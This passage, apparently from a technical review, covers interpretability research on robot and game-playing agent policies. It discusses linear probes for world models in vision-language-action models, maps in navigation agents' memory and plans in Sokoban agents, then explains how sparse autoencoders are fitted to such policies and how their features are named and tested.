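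Predictable motion could explain the rest of the advantage. OpenVLA's activations must contain information about the coming action, because the later layers compute the action from them. If the hand is about to move left, the next images will show it further left, so a probe that detects the coming movement can predict much of the change. The paper's theoretical argument describes the same situation, treating the robot under a fixed policy as a closed loop, $e_{t+1}=F(e_t)$, in which the current scene determines the next and the action never varies independently. Averaging may also contribute, because it removes much of the information about where things are from the embeddings, whereas the activations pass through layers that can combine information from different patches before the averaging.

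A world model should also predict what would happen if the robot did something else. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, turn this into a definition. Let $x$ be the physical state, $\lambda(x)$ the policy's representation of it, $\mathbf u$ a candidate sequence of actions and $F_{\mathbf u}(x)$ the state that results. A quantity $\psi$, such as the height of the bowl, admits linear probing if some function $\gamma_\psi$ of the actions satisfies

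$$\psi(F_{\mathbf u}(x)) = \langle \lambda(x), \gamma_\psi(\mathbf u)\rangle$$

for every state and every candidate. The direction of the probe thus depends on the action under consideration, whereas an ordinary probe has one fixed direction for the present value.

Jeong and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, a representation exists that satisfies this equation to any desired accuracy for several quantities at once. A trained policy need not have such a representation. They then tested OpenVLA-OFT and found that linear probes of this kind were competitive with much more flexible nonlinear ones.

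Passing this test is still not always evidence of a world model, because the probe can supply the missing knowledge. For example, if a hand at position $x$ moves by $u$, it ends at $x+u$, which is the product of $\lambda=(x,1)$ and $\gamma=(1,u)$. The representation contains only the present position and a constant, and the probe does the addition. Predicting how objects move is a harder test. Whether a push moves a cup depends on where the hand touches it, so a probe would need much more information from the policy to predict the cup's motion correctly for several different pushes from the same scene.

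Molinari and colleagues made no interventions, and they note that averaging over patches prevented them from doing so. Their result therefore does not test the second condition for grounding, and predictable motion would explain it as well as a world model would.

Training a policy to predict the future doesn't guarantee that the second condition holds either. World action models are robot policies built on video models that learn to predict future observations as well as actions. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) tested the connection between prediction and action by erasing directions that carry information about the future from four consecutive layers at a time. The erasure changed only the action pathway's input, not the video model itself. The paper concludes that the action pathway uses this information only weakly and proposes extra layers to convert the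 predictions into a form the pathway can use.

### Maps in the memory of navigation agents

OpenVLA receives one image at a time, so anything a probe finds in it must come from that image and the instruction. An agent with memory can also represent things it no longer senses. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studied agents with no camera or touch sensor. These agents moved through simulated copies of real houses towards a point given by coordinates, and received only the goal, their own position and their heading. An LSTM, a network that carries a memory vector from one step to the next, controlled them.

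The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts in unfamiliar houses, mostly by following walls. When their memory was limited to the latest observation, they almost always failed. A linear probe on the memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory were enough for 96% accuracy. The current position alone doesn't reveal a collision, so the network must have combined it with information from the previous step.

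To look for a map, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network, the decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, restricted to places within 2.5 m of its path. They scored the plans by intersection over union, the area where predicted and true free space overlap divided by the area that either covers. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent that had travelled the same route. This control matters because the decoder also learns what houses usually look like. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the memory supplies only part of such a map.

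Another experiment tested whether the memory was useful for navigation. A second agent of the same design began at the same starting point with the first agent's final memory. It cut out detours and had a path efficiency, a score that combines success with route length, of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. Agents given an empty memory or an untrained agent's memory scored about 13 points lower than the agent given the first agent's memory. This gap is a better estimate of the memory's value than the full 22-point difference, which includes whatever the second agent gained in other ways. The transplanted memory helped equally on the way back from goal to start.

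These agents meet the first condition in a limited sense. Their memory tracks the layout of houses they have never been in, but they have no vision, so changes in appearance can't affect it. The evidence for the second condition is indirect, because Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent to use the transplanted memory. The experiment shows that the memory contains useful spatial information. If adding a wall to the original agent's encoded map made the agent take a detour, that would show that it steers by the map.

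Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera. They suspect that vision allowed simpler solutions, which is a reason not to expect maps in a robot policy that sees its surroundings. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists efficient mapping as a difficulty for navigation policies trained from sensors to actions, and reports that researchers have begun to add explicit mapping systems to real robots.

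Jin and Jia's maze agent has a small field of view and memory, and it reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. To compare its 128 memory values with its behaviour, they converted each path into a 21 × 21 pixel greyscale image. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of memory values and combinations of pixels that correlate most strongly. The ten best pairs each had a correlation above 0.8. Searching so many combinations can produce high correlations by chance, so the result is informative only to the extent that it holds on new data or exceeds the correlations found when paths are randomly matched with memory values.

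Disturbing the memory dimensions involved doubled the length of the paths and halved the success rate. The network evidently depends on these dimensions, but this doesn't show that they work as a map. They match the agent's route, which may differ from the layout of the walls. A stronger test would change the encoded direction of the goal and check whether the agent heads in the new direction.

### Plans in game-playing agents

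VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters, was trained on 70,000 hours of human play and then with reinforcement learning. It takes three to ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, but its memory covers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined its attention weights, which determine how much each earlier frame contributes to the current computation. VPT gave most weight to the latest three or four frames and to a few key frames further back, such as one in which it had just broken a block of stone. The paper suggests, speculatively, that the key frames indicate which part of the task VPT has reached. A probe could test this, for example by predicting from the activations whether the agent has a stone pickaxe when none is in view.

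Jucys and colleagues also found a clear failure of grounding. When they held a villager in brown clothes in place under green leaves, where it resembled a tree trunk, VPT punched it to death in roughly 30% of episodes. They call this goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation, but a recognition error explains the behaviour just as well. They did not locate the representation that triggers the attack, but it responds to an appearance that this villager shares with trees, so it fails the first condition even though VPT acts on it.

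VPT also shows why such behavioural tests need many rollouts. It samples each action from the probabilities its network computes, so identical starts can end differently. In one episode, Jucys and colleagues gave it enough logs to build a crafting table, but it threw them away and went to find a tree. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again.

Researchers have since directly edited an agent's plans in a simpler game, Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned from reward, without a built-in model of the game. The agent plays on an 8 × 8 board, and its recurrent network has three layers, each with 32 memory values for every square. The network updates its memory three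 times before each move.

Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Both probes could also answer "never". Because that is the right answer for most squares, Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1, which gives equal weight to each possible answer and so doesn't reward always answering "never". The simplest probes received only the 32 values for the square, and on 1,000 new episodes they did far better than probes on the raw board.

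When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, its decoded plans matched its later moves better over successive updates. So the network kept improving its plan while the board stayed the same, which a fixed reaction to the board would not explain.

To test whether the agent follows these plans, they built levels that offer a short and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length:

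| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors for the agent's route worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied across the five sets with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. A single random vector would therefore have been a poor control. The probe vectors still worked much better, and the agent followed the altered plan. This is strong evidence for the second condition.

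The first condition is easier to meet in Sokoban than on a robot, because the agent receives a symbolic board on which a box always has the same code. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the plan adapts when walls appear or disappear, but they did not test changes of appearance. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a study of a similar agent, objects instead that most of the simple levels Bush and colleagues used don't require long-term planning. It tests its probes on difficult levels that an agent can't solve by always making the move that looks best at the time.

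*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) went beyond probes and examined the weights of a Sokoban network. The researchers found that the network stores future moves in particular channels of its memory. The weights connecting these channels encode how each action changes a position, and so extend a plan forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Negative values at obstacles travel back along a blocked route and erase its last steps, so another route can emerge.

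These weights contain part of a model of how actions change the board. This is better evidence of a world model than Molinari and colleagues have for OpenVLA, because it identifies the computation linking each possible action to its effect. The analysis is also easier because the network's memory has the same grid layout as the board. A VLA's activations aren't arranged to match the positions of objects in three-dimensional space, so researchers have to find the relevant directions before they can study how the weights connect them.

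## Fitting a sparse autoencoder to a robot policy

Unlike a probe, which can only find quantities someone has labelled in advance, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and can find quantities nobody thought to look for. Training one SAE on a robot policy took Jin and colleagues only a few GPU-hours, but it requires choosing which activations to record, how many features to allow and how to put the SAE's output back into the policy. A poor choice can leave the robot unable to complete any task, even if the SAE looks excellent on recorded data.

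### Recording the activations

Researchers first run the policy and store the vectors that one layer computes. Jin and colleagues recorded 50 closed-loop rollouts of each LIBERO task. Demonstrations are another source and require no rollouts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) computed feature statistics on the fine-tuning data. However, demonstrations mostly contain states that a competent operator reached. An SAE used while the policy acts also processes activations from the policy's own mistakes, which rollouts are more likely to include. Grant and colleagues used activations from successful rollouts only for their main comparison of SAEs.

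An SAE can fail outside the setting it was trained on. Grant and colleagues trained one on activations from the first layer of X-VLA in LIBERO. It reconstructed LIBERO activations from that layer with an $R^2$ of 0.99, but reached only 0.34 on activations from a different simulated robot, the WidowX arm. Halfway through the network, the LIBERO SAEs did no better on WidowX than a constant guess.

Researchers also have to choose a stream and a layer. In π0.5, Jin and colleagues and Swann and colleagues each spread four SAEs across the layers of the backbone and four across those of the action expert. Of the two groups, only Swann and colleagues included the backbone's last layer.

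The action expert processes 50 action tokens for each chunk and refines them in ten steps, so a single chunk yields up to 500 vectors per layer. Jin and colleagues index each vector by its refinement step and its place in the chunk, so they can match it to the moment the arm carries out the corresponding action. Vectors from the early refinement steps partly reflect the random noise that the expert starts from, so the SAE has to reconstruct some of that noise too.

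### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $h$ be an activation with $n$ numbers. The basic SAE, which *Llama Scope* (2024) describes for the language model Llama 3.1, computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The code $z$ contains one strength for each of the $m$ features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$, so the reconstruction is $\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$.

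Minimising the reconstruction error alone would give no reason to use few features. The older remedy is an L1 penalty on the strengths:

$$\mathcal L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could halve every strength and double every direction, which lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The penalty also biases the strengths. If an activation is $s$ times a direction of length 1, and the SAE gives that direction strength $z$, the loss is $(s-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = s-\lambda/2$. The SAE therefore underestimates the strength by $\lambda/2$, and it misses the feature if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$.

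The SAEs in all three robot studies avoid this bias by limiting the number of active features directly. Grant and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(W(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^{\top}z + b$$

Their encoder and decoder share one matrix, $W$, and $k$ is 64. Swann and colleagues also use TopK, but they rescale each activation to length 1 before encoding it and restore its original length afterwards. The encoder therefore responds only to the activation's direction.

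TopK gives every token the same number of features, no matter how much is happening. BatchTopK, which Jin and colleagues use, ranks the feature strengths across a batch of $B$ activations and keeps the largest $kB$. With $k=64$ and batches of 40,000, it keeps 2.56 million strengths per batch. One token may use 100 features and another 30, as long as the average is 64.

Both methods can leave features dead. A feature that isn't among the selected ones doesn't affect the reconstruction, so training has no reason to adjust it, and it may never become active. To revive such features, all three studies add an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains them on whatever the live features missed. Grant and colleagues write it as

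$$\mathcal L = \lVert r\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2, \qquad r = h-\hat h$$

where $\hat r$ is a reconstruction of the error $r$ from the 512 dead features with the largest values. Swann and colleagues count a feature as dead once it has been inactive for 500 training steps.

### How many features

The studies differ widely in the size of their dictionaries:

| Study | Part of the policy | Width | Features | Active at a time |
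|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swann and colleagues | π0.5 backbone | 2,048 | 2,048 | 100 |
| Swann and colleagues | π0.5 action expert | 1,024 | 1,024 | 64 |
| Jin and colleagues | OpenVLA | 4,096 | 32,768 | about 64 |
| Jin and colleagues | π0.5 backbone | 2,048 | 2,048 | about 64 |
| Jin and colleagues | π0.5 action expert, simulation | 1,024 | 1,024 | about 64 |
| Jin and colleagues | π0.5 action expert, physical arm | 1,024 | 8,192 | about 64 |
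| Grant and colleagues | Five VLAs | 480 to 4,096 | 4 or 8 times the width | 64 |

If a layer uses superposition to represent more quantities than it has dimensions, a dictionary must be larger than the layer's width to give each quantity its own direction. Swann and colleagues still kept their dictionary no larger than the layer's width, because larger ones contained far more dead features and were about as easy to interpret.

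An SAE's nominal size can also overstate how many features it uses. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, only 3.1% of the features in Jin and colleagues' SAEs were ever active. That is about 1,000 live features, a quarter of the layer's width. In the action expert at layer 5, 14.8% were ever active, or about 150 features. With 64 active at a time, more than 40% of those 150 contribute to a typical activation, so the code is hardly sparse.

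Narrow data may be part of the reason, since each SAE was trained on only the ten tasks of one LIBERO suite. But the backbone SAEs were trained on data from the same suites and had almost no dead features. Their image and text tokens probably vary more than action tokens do.

### Two ways to return the result to the policy

An SAE's output can replace the original activation or supply only the intended change to it. Suppose the activation is $h=(0.92, 1.19)$ and the only active feature has the unit direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder gives this feature a strength of 1.5. If the decoder has no offset, the reconstruction is $1.5\times(0.6, 0.8) = (0.90, 1.20)$, and the error is $(0.02, -0.01)$.

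With replacement, the policy continues with the decoder's output:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{Dec}(z')$$

Here $z'$ is the code after any edit. Without an edit, the policy receives $(0.90, 1.20)$. Halving the feature changes this to $(0.45, 0.60)$. Neither vector includes the reconstruction error.

Difference write-back adds only the change in the reconstruction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z)$$

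Halving the feature now subtracts $(0.45, 0.60)$ from the original activation and gives $(0.47, 0.59)$. This differs from the replacement result by exactly the reconstruction error, $(0.02, -0.01)$, which remains in the policy's activation.

The error is only about 1.5% of the activation's length, but a later layer may depend on it. Suppose that layer computes $0.8h_1 - 0.6h_2$, which the feature doesn't affect because its direction is perpendicular to $(0.8, -0.6)$. The result is 0.022 for both the original activation and the activation after difference write-back, but zero after replacement. If the layer multiplies this value by 100, the result is 2.2 in the first two cases and still zero after replacement.

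Difference write-back is the safer way to edit a policy, but it can't test the SAE, because without an edit it returns the original activation even if the SAE is useless. It also leaves in place any part of a quantity that the SAE failed to capture. If ablating a feature has little effect, the quantity it represents may be unimportant, or the SAE may have captured only part of that quantity. Jin and colleagues therefore use replacement to check an SAE and difference write-back to edit single features.

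### Accurate reconstruction can still ruin the behaviour

The usual offline check is the fraction of variance explained, which is $R^2$ applied to whole activations instead of a single labelled quantity.

Jin and colleagues also measured success with replacement, running each of the 40 LIBERO tasks ten times per layer while the reconstruction stood in for the activation. The averages over the four suites were:

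| Part of the policy (success without SAE) | Layer | Variance explained | Success with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (68.0%) | 0 | 0.911 | 0.0% |
| | 16 | 0.999 | 0.0% |
| | 24 | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| | 31 | 0.995 | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone (96.8%) | 0 | 0.982 | 96.5% |
| | 5 | 0.987 | 96.5% |
| | 11 | 0.963 | 97.8% |
| | 16 | 0.996 | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert (96.4%) | 0 | 0.997 | 96.5% |
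| | 5 | 0.997 | 95.8% |
| | 11 | 0.984 | 95.8% |
| | 17 | 0.959 | 97.2% |

At layer 16, OpenVLA failed every rollout although the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance. At layer 17 of the action expert, an SAE that explained less of the variance did no visible harm. Explained variance gives most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, but an action can depend on directions in which they vary little. If one coordinate has a variance of 999 and another a variance of 1, an SAE that reproduces the first and outputs a constant for the second explains 99.9% of the variance but loses a gripper command that depends only on the second.

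Counting positions without real input can also inflate the score. The backbone SAEs were trained on all positions, including a block reserved for an absent camera and the padding after the instruction. When Jin and colleagues counted only positions with real input, the layer averages ranged from 0.852 to 0.995.

A separate test on OpenVLA suggests that the SAE codes lose relevant information. Jin and colleagues averaged the codes over each rollout and trained a probe to predict whether the rollout had succeeded. On LIBERO-Spatial, the probe's balanced accuracy (chance is 50%) was 79.4% with the codes and 97.6% with the original activations. The gap was smaller on the other three suites.

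Jin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two policies to OpenVLA's use of action bins, since π0.5 outputs continuous actions. OpenVLA picks the highest-scoring bin for each action token, so if two bins have nearly equal scores, a small error in the activation can reverse their order. OpenVLA then uses the wrong token as input when it predicts the remaining ones. An error at layer 16 also passes through 15 more layers that can amplify it, whereas one at layer 31 goes almost directly to the output.

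This account is plausible but incomplete. Shifting to a neighbouring bin changes a movement by only 1/256 of its range, which a robot should easily correct. Complete failure requires larger jumps. These are possible because the bins are separate vocabulary items, so the second most likely bin need not be next to the most likely one, but Jin and colleagues don't report how far the chosen bins moved.

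Grant and colleagues provide independent support. Their SAEs for the original OpenVLA reached an $R^2$ between 0.87 and 0.96, but replacing activations with the SAE reconstructions caused complete failure at every layer except the last. OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same backbone but outputs continuous values, averaged 80.1% success across its 32 layers, compared with 95.4% without an SAE. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bins, though, because OpenVLA-OFT also generates eight actions in a single pass. As a result, an error in one token can't feed into the next, and the policy receives new images less often.

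Policies that output continuous actions can also fail when SAE reconstructions replace their activations. In Grant and colleagues' experiments with π0.5 on LIBERO-Object, success ranged from 55% to 100% depending on the expert layer. At two expert layers, success averaged over the four suites was 45% with 32 active features and 85% with 128, and the higher rate was about the same as without an SAE. Sparser codes are easier to read, but here they left out information that the policy needed.

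Replacing less of the activation with an SAE's reconstruction reduces the policy's performance less. At OpenVLA's last layer, Jin and colleagues compared an SAE for the whole residual stream with one for the layer's feed-forward output, which is only part of what that stream carries. Success on LIBERO-Spatial was 67% with the residual-stream SAE and 83% with the feed-forward SAE. They still chose the residual stream for their experiments because ablating its features affected behaviour more.

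The failures recurred across training runs. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs for OpenVLA's last layer from three random seeds, and success on LIBERO-Goal averaged 32% with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, compared with 76% for the unedited policy from the same starting positions. The dictionaries were less consistent. Of the five features most closely linked to key moments of the tasks, at most two matched between any pair of seeds. One SAE may use a single feature where another uses several, so an individual feature partly depends on the random seed.

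### Pooling the action tokens

A policy that generates a chunk has a separate activation for each action token. An SAE can encode these one by one, or it can encode their average, which is faster and gives one code per chunk, though it also affects how general the features appear to be. For a chunk of 50 actions, let

$$h_j = \bar h + \delta_j, \qquad j = 1,\dots,50$$

where $\bar h$ is the average over the chunk and $\delta_j$ is what distinguishes token $j$. A pooled SAE reconstructs only $\bar h$. With replacement, the same vector goes into all 50 positions and every $\delta_j$ disappears, so even a perfect SAE would remove the differences between the actions.

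The offline score doesn't reveal this because it measures only how well the SAE reproduces the average. In π0.5's action expert, the pooled SAEs of Grant and colleagues had an $R^2$ above 0.95, but hardly any rollouts succeeded. They compared pooled and per-token SAEs, along with a third kind that has an extra loss discussed below, on LIBERO:

| Model | No SAE | Per token | Pooled | Per token with temporal loss |
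|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 71.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 46.2% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| SmolVLA (expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action layers) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 76.2% |

These values are averages over layers. The collapse of π0.5 under pooling persisted with 32 and with 128 active features, across three random seeds, and with a quarter of the training data.

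Grant and colleagues infer that action tokens in π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT carry distinct information about the phase of the movement, while those in the other three models are nearly the same at every position. Similar tokens would explain why pooling does little harm, but not why it works better on X-VLA than keeping the tokens separate. Pooling may work better there because the pooled SAE has an easier task. At X-VLA's first layer, its normalised error was 0.006, compared with 0.010 for the per-token SAE. Per-token errors also differ between positions, which could make successive actions inconsistent.

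On LIBERO-Object, replacing activations in π0.5's backbone with pooled reconstructions caused complete failure at layers 0 to 12, but at layers 14 to 17 the policy still succeeded in 60% to 85% of rollouts. Grant and colleagues suggest that the late layers encode the goal and scene in a form that varies little between positions. A simpler explanation is that the late edits may have had little opportunity to affect the movement. The action expert reads intermediate results from every backbone layer, so a change after layer 14 reaches it only through the three layers that follow, and a change after layer 17 doesn't reach it at all.

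Whether pooling is safe also depends on the information being pooled. Grant and colleagues gave X-VLA a meaningless instruction and added a signal to its language pathway that carried the real one. When they reconstructed this signal with a per-token SAE, the policy completed the chosen task in 54 of 90 rollouts. When they pooled the signal and reconstructed it with a pooled SAE, the policy did so in two, about as often as with a random signal. Pooling therefore destroyed the instruction, even though the same model's action layers tolerate pooling.

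Difference write-back should prevent most of the damage, because it shifts all 50 activations by the same vector and keeps every $\delta_j$. Grant and colleagues tested it with pooled SAEs at one setting for each of three models. Success rose from 0.0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA. They have no such result for π0.5. The gains for GR00T and X-VLA may not be typical, since these settings started near zero, while success under replacement with pooled SAEs averaged above 80% on both models.

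Grant and colleagues also state that the choice of write-back method does not matter for per-token SAEs because they do not pool. The two-dimensional example contradicts this, since replacement discards each token's reconstruction error and difference write-back keeps it. Without an edit, difference write-back would leave X-VLA at its normal 95.2%, whereas per-token replacement lowered it to 50.6%.

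### Making consecutive codes similar

Grant and colleagues also tested whether pushing the codes of neighbouring control steps closer together would close the gap between per-token and pooled SAEs. They trained per-token SAEs with a temporal-contrastive loss, which researchers had developed for SAEs on language models. It rewards the SAE for giving the same token position similar codes at consecutive control steps. For a batch of $N$ codes, it adds

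$$\mathcal L_{\text{contr}} = -\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z_t^i, z_{t-1}^i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s(z_t^i, z_{t-1}^j)/\tau\big)}$$

to the reconstruction loss, together with a matching term in which the two steps trade places. Here $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$, the temperature, is 1. The loss falls when a code resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles the other codes in the batch.

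With the new loss, success fell on all five models compared with ordinary per-token SAEs. To find out why, Grant and colleagues examined the codes at layer 8. Under the ordinary loss, codes at consecutive steps already had a cosine similarity of 0.86 and shared 61% to 71% of their combined active features, against 12% to 18% for random pairs. Changing which features were active could therefore reduce the new loss only slightly, so training mainly evened out their strengths, which raised the similarity to 0.997. If a feature's strength tracks the hand's height, for example, equal strengths at consecutive steps obscure the hand's descent, and the policy loses some information about how far the movement has progressed.

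The temperature probably makes this worse. For a batch of 512 codes with cosines between 0 and 1, the ideal case is a similarity of 1 to the predecessor and 0 to everything else. Even then, the fraction inside the logarithm is only $e/(e+511)$, or about 0.5%. The pull on each pair is proportional to one minus this fraction, so it hardly weakens as the codes become identical. The lowest possible loss is about 5.24, and the SAEs for π0.5 reached 5.26.

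π0.5 and X-VLA provide the clearest evidence for this explanation, because their SAEs still reconstructed the activations with an $R^2$ of at least 0.97 and success dropped anyway. In SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, the new loss also made reconstruction much worse, which could account for the lower success without any loss of timing. OpenVLA-OFT had too little training data as well. Grant and colleagues gave the contrastive loss the same weight as in the original method and tried no other, so a smaller weight might make the codes change more smoothly at less cost to the behaviour.

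## Naming features and testing whether they generalise

An SAE gives each feature a direction and a record of when it was active, but no name. Swann and colleagues note on their project page that a direction isn't guaranteed to match a single human concept, so researchers have to check each feature's meaning against something outside the SAE. Swann and colleagues use video, Jin and colleagues use changes in the arm's motion, and Ahmed and colleagues use a fixed list of facts about the scene and the coming action. The choice affects what a policy seems to have learned. In one account, nearly all of its features are traces of particular demonstrations, while in another, dozens of its features have names that still hold in new rollouts.

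### Watching video beside activation traces

Swann and colleagues name features much as researchers name those in language models, but they use demonstrations instead of passages of text. They call a feature interpretable if its activity consistently coincides with an identifiable event or visual state, both within and across demonstrations.

Labelling starts with a randomly chosen demonstration and a heatmap of its 50 to 100 most active features at one layer, aligned with the camera images. Short, strong bursts at a grasp or a placement suggest a general feature, and steady activity throughout suggests a memorised one. Each feature is then checked in the ten demonstrations where it is most active. It is "general" if its bursts mark the same kind of event across these ten and recur in other demonstrations. It is "memorised" if its activity is sustained and the ten come from no more than two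 scenes. Activation statistics across the whole dataset must also support the label, and ambiguous features are left unlabelled.

Four features from layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, each active in more than 99% of the LIBERO demonstrations, illustrate the general kind:

| Feature | Name | When it is active |
|---|---|---|
| F1129 | Grasp and placement | At each grasp and each placement, so twice in a task with one object and four times in a task with two |
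| F1902 | Transport | While the arm carries an object, more strongly as it nears the goal |
| F128 | Alignment | When the hand is above the object before a grasp, more strongly as the object moves to the centre of the wrist camera's image |
| F445 | Completion | As the hand nears the place where the object belongs, mainly for the last object of the task |

A trace can fit more than one name. F128 also activates if the arm returns to directly above the object after placing it, which fits "hand above an object" better than "about to grasp". The rise of F1902 could reflect the distance to the goal or the time since the grasp. Video can't settle these questions, but steering experiments with both features provide some evidence.

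In DROID, F158 activates at transitions between stages of a task, including 16 times in a demonstration where the robot moves eight bottles. F586 responds to pinching thin objects such as plate edges and towels, and about half as strongly to wider grasps, so it may encode how far the gripper is open. Some features fall between the two categories. F322 is most active when the gripper grasps chess pieces in one particular office, but it also responds weakly to chess boards elsewhere.

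### Scoring features against events in the arm's motion

Naming features by eye takes effort for each one, and the person sees the feature's activity before deciding which event it marks. Jin and colleagues instead define the events first, without using the SAE. They reduce the path of the robot's hand to the fewest points that keep straight lines between them within a set error of the real path. These points, called keyframes, tend to fall where the hand changes direction or speed, and a rollout has about four to seven of them.

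For each keyframe, Jin and colleagues combine an embedding of five camera images, the hand's position and gripper command, and how far the rollout has progressed. Position alone doesn't identify an event, because a robot may grasp and release an object in nearly the same place. They cluster similar keyframes within each task and keep the clusters that occur in at least half of that task's rollouts, which leaves 173 of 230 clusters for OpenVLA and 172 of 200 for π0.5. Each remaining cluster counts as one event, such as the gripper closing on a bowl.

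A feature scores highly if its activity changes at these events. The method takes the activity from five steps before a keyframe to five steps after it and compares it with three templates, where $\delta$ is the number of steps from the keyframe:

$$q_{\text{pulse}}(\delta) = 1-\frac{|\delta|}{6}, \qquad q_{\text{up}}(\delta) = \begin{cases}-1 & \delta<0\\ +1 & \delta\ge 0\end{cases}, \qquad q_{\text{down}} = -q_{\text{up}}$$

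The method shifts each template to a mean of zero and scales it to unit norm. It then multiplies the template by the feature's activity at each timestep, adds the results, and sets negative totals to zero. Suppose a feature is at 0 until the gripper closes and at 1 from then on. It scores 1.65 on the step up, 0.26 on the pulse and 0 on the step down, while a feature that stays at 1 throughout scores 0 on all three. The score grows with the size of the change, so a step from 0 to 2 would score 3.30, and a strong feature can outrank a weaker one that marks the event just as clearly.

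Jin and colleagues rank the features by averaging the scores within each rollout, keeping the best template, and then averaging over rollouts and events. At OpenVLA's last layer, the top-ranked features overlap by only 5% with those with the highest average activity. In π0.5 the overlap is 48%.

The method ranks features but doesn't name them. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives each OpenVLA event a short phrase and one of six phases, such as "contact", but these labels describe the event and aren't used in the scoring. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. In OpenVLA, a few features score highly on many different events, so naming one after its highest-scoring event would make it seem more specific than it is. The method also misses events that don't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

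### Keeping only the names that hold on new rollouts

Ahmed and colleagues choose the possible names for features before they examine any feature. Their method, MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), distinguishes state concepts, such as "bowl grasped", from decision concepts, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels each concept as true or false at each frame. For a physical robot, software derives the labels from the arm's motion, sensors in the hand and the outlines of objects in camera images.

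A feature fires when its strength exceeds a chosen level, which can be 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the highest strength it reached while the SAE was training. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of activations on which the feature fires and $\mathcal X$ the set on which a concept is true. The fit between them has two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\mathcal F\cap\mathcal X|}{|\mathcal F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\mathcal F\cap\mathcal X|}{|\mathcal X|}$$

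Suppose a feature fires on 200 frames, and the gripper is about to close in 190 of those and in 500 frames overall. The precision is then 190/200 = 0.95 and the recall is 190/500 = 0.38. A name requires a precision of at least 0.9, a recall of at least 0.05 and at least 50 firings, so "gripper closing next" qualifies.

If several combinations of concept and firing level qualify, the rule selects the one with the highest recall. Raising the level might leave 80 firings, 79 of them correct. Precision would rise to 0.99, but recall would fall to 0.16, so the rule would keep the lower level. The recall requirement also excludes concepts that are true most of the time. If "hand above the table" were true on 5,000 frames, including all 200 firings, its precision would be 1 but its recall only 0.04.

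Ahmed and colleagues then test the name on held-out rollouts, keeping the concept and the firing level fixed. The name must meet the same requirements there, with firings in at least five rollouts and no more than half of the firings from any one rollout.

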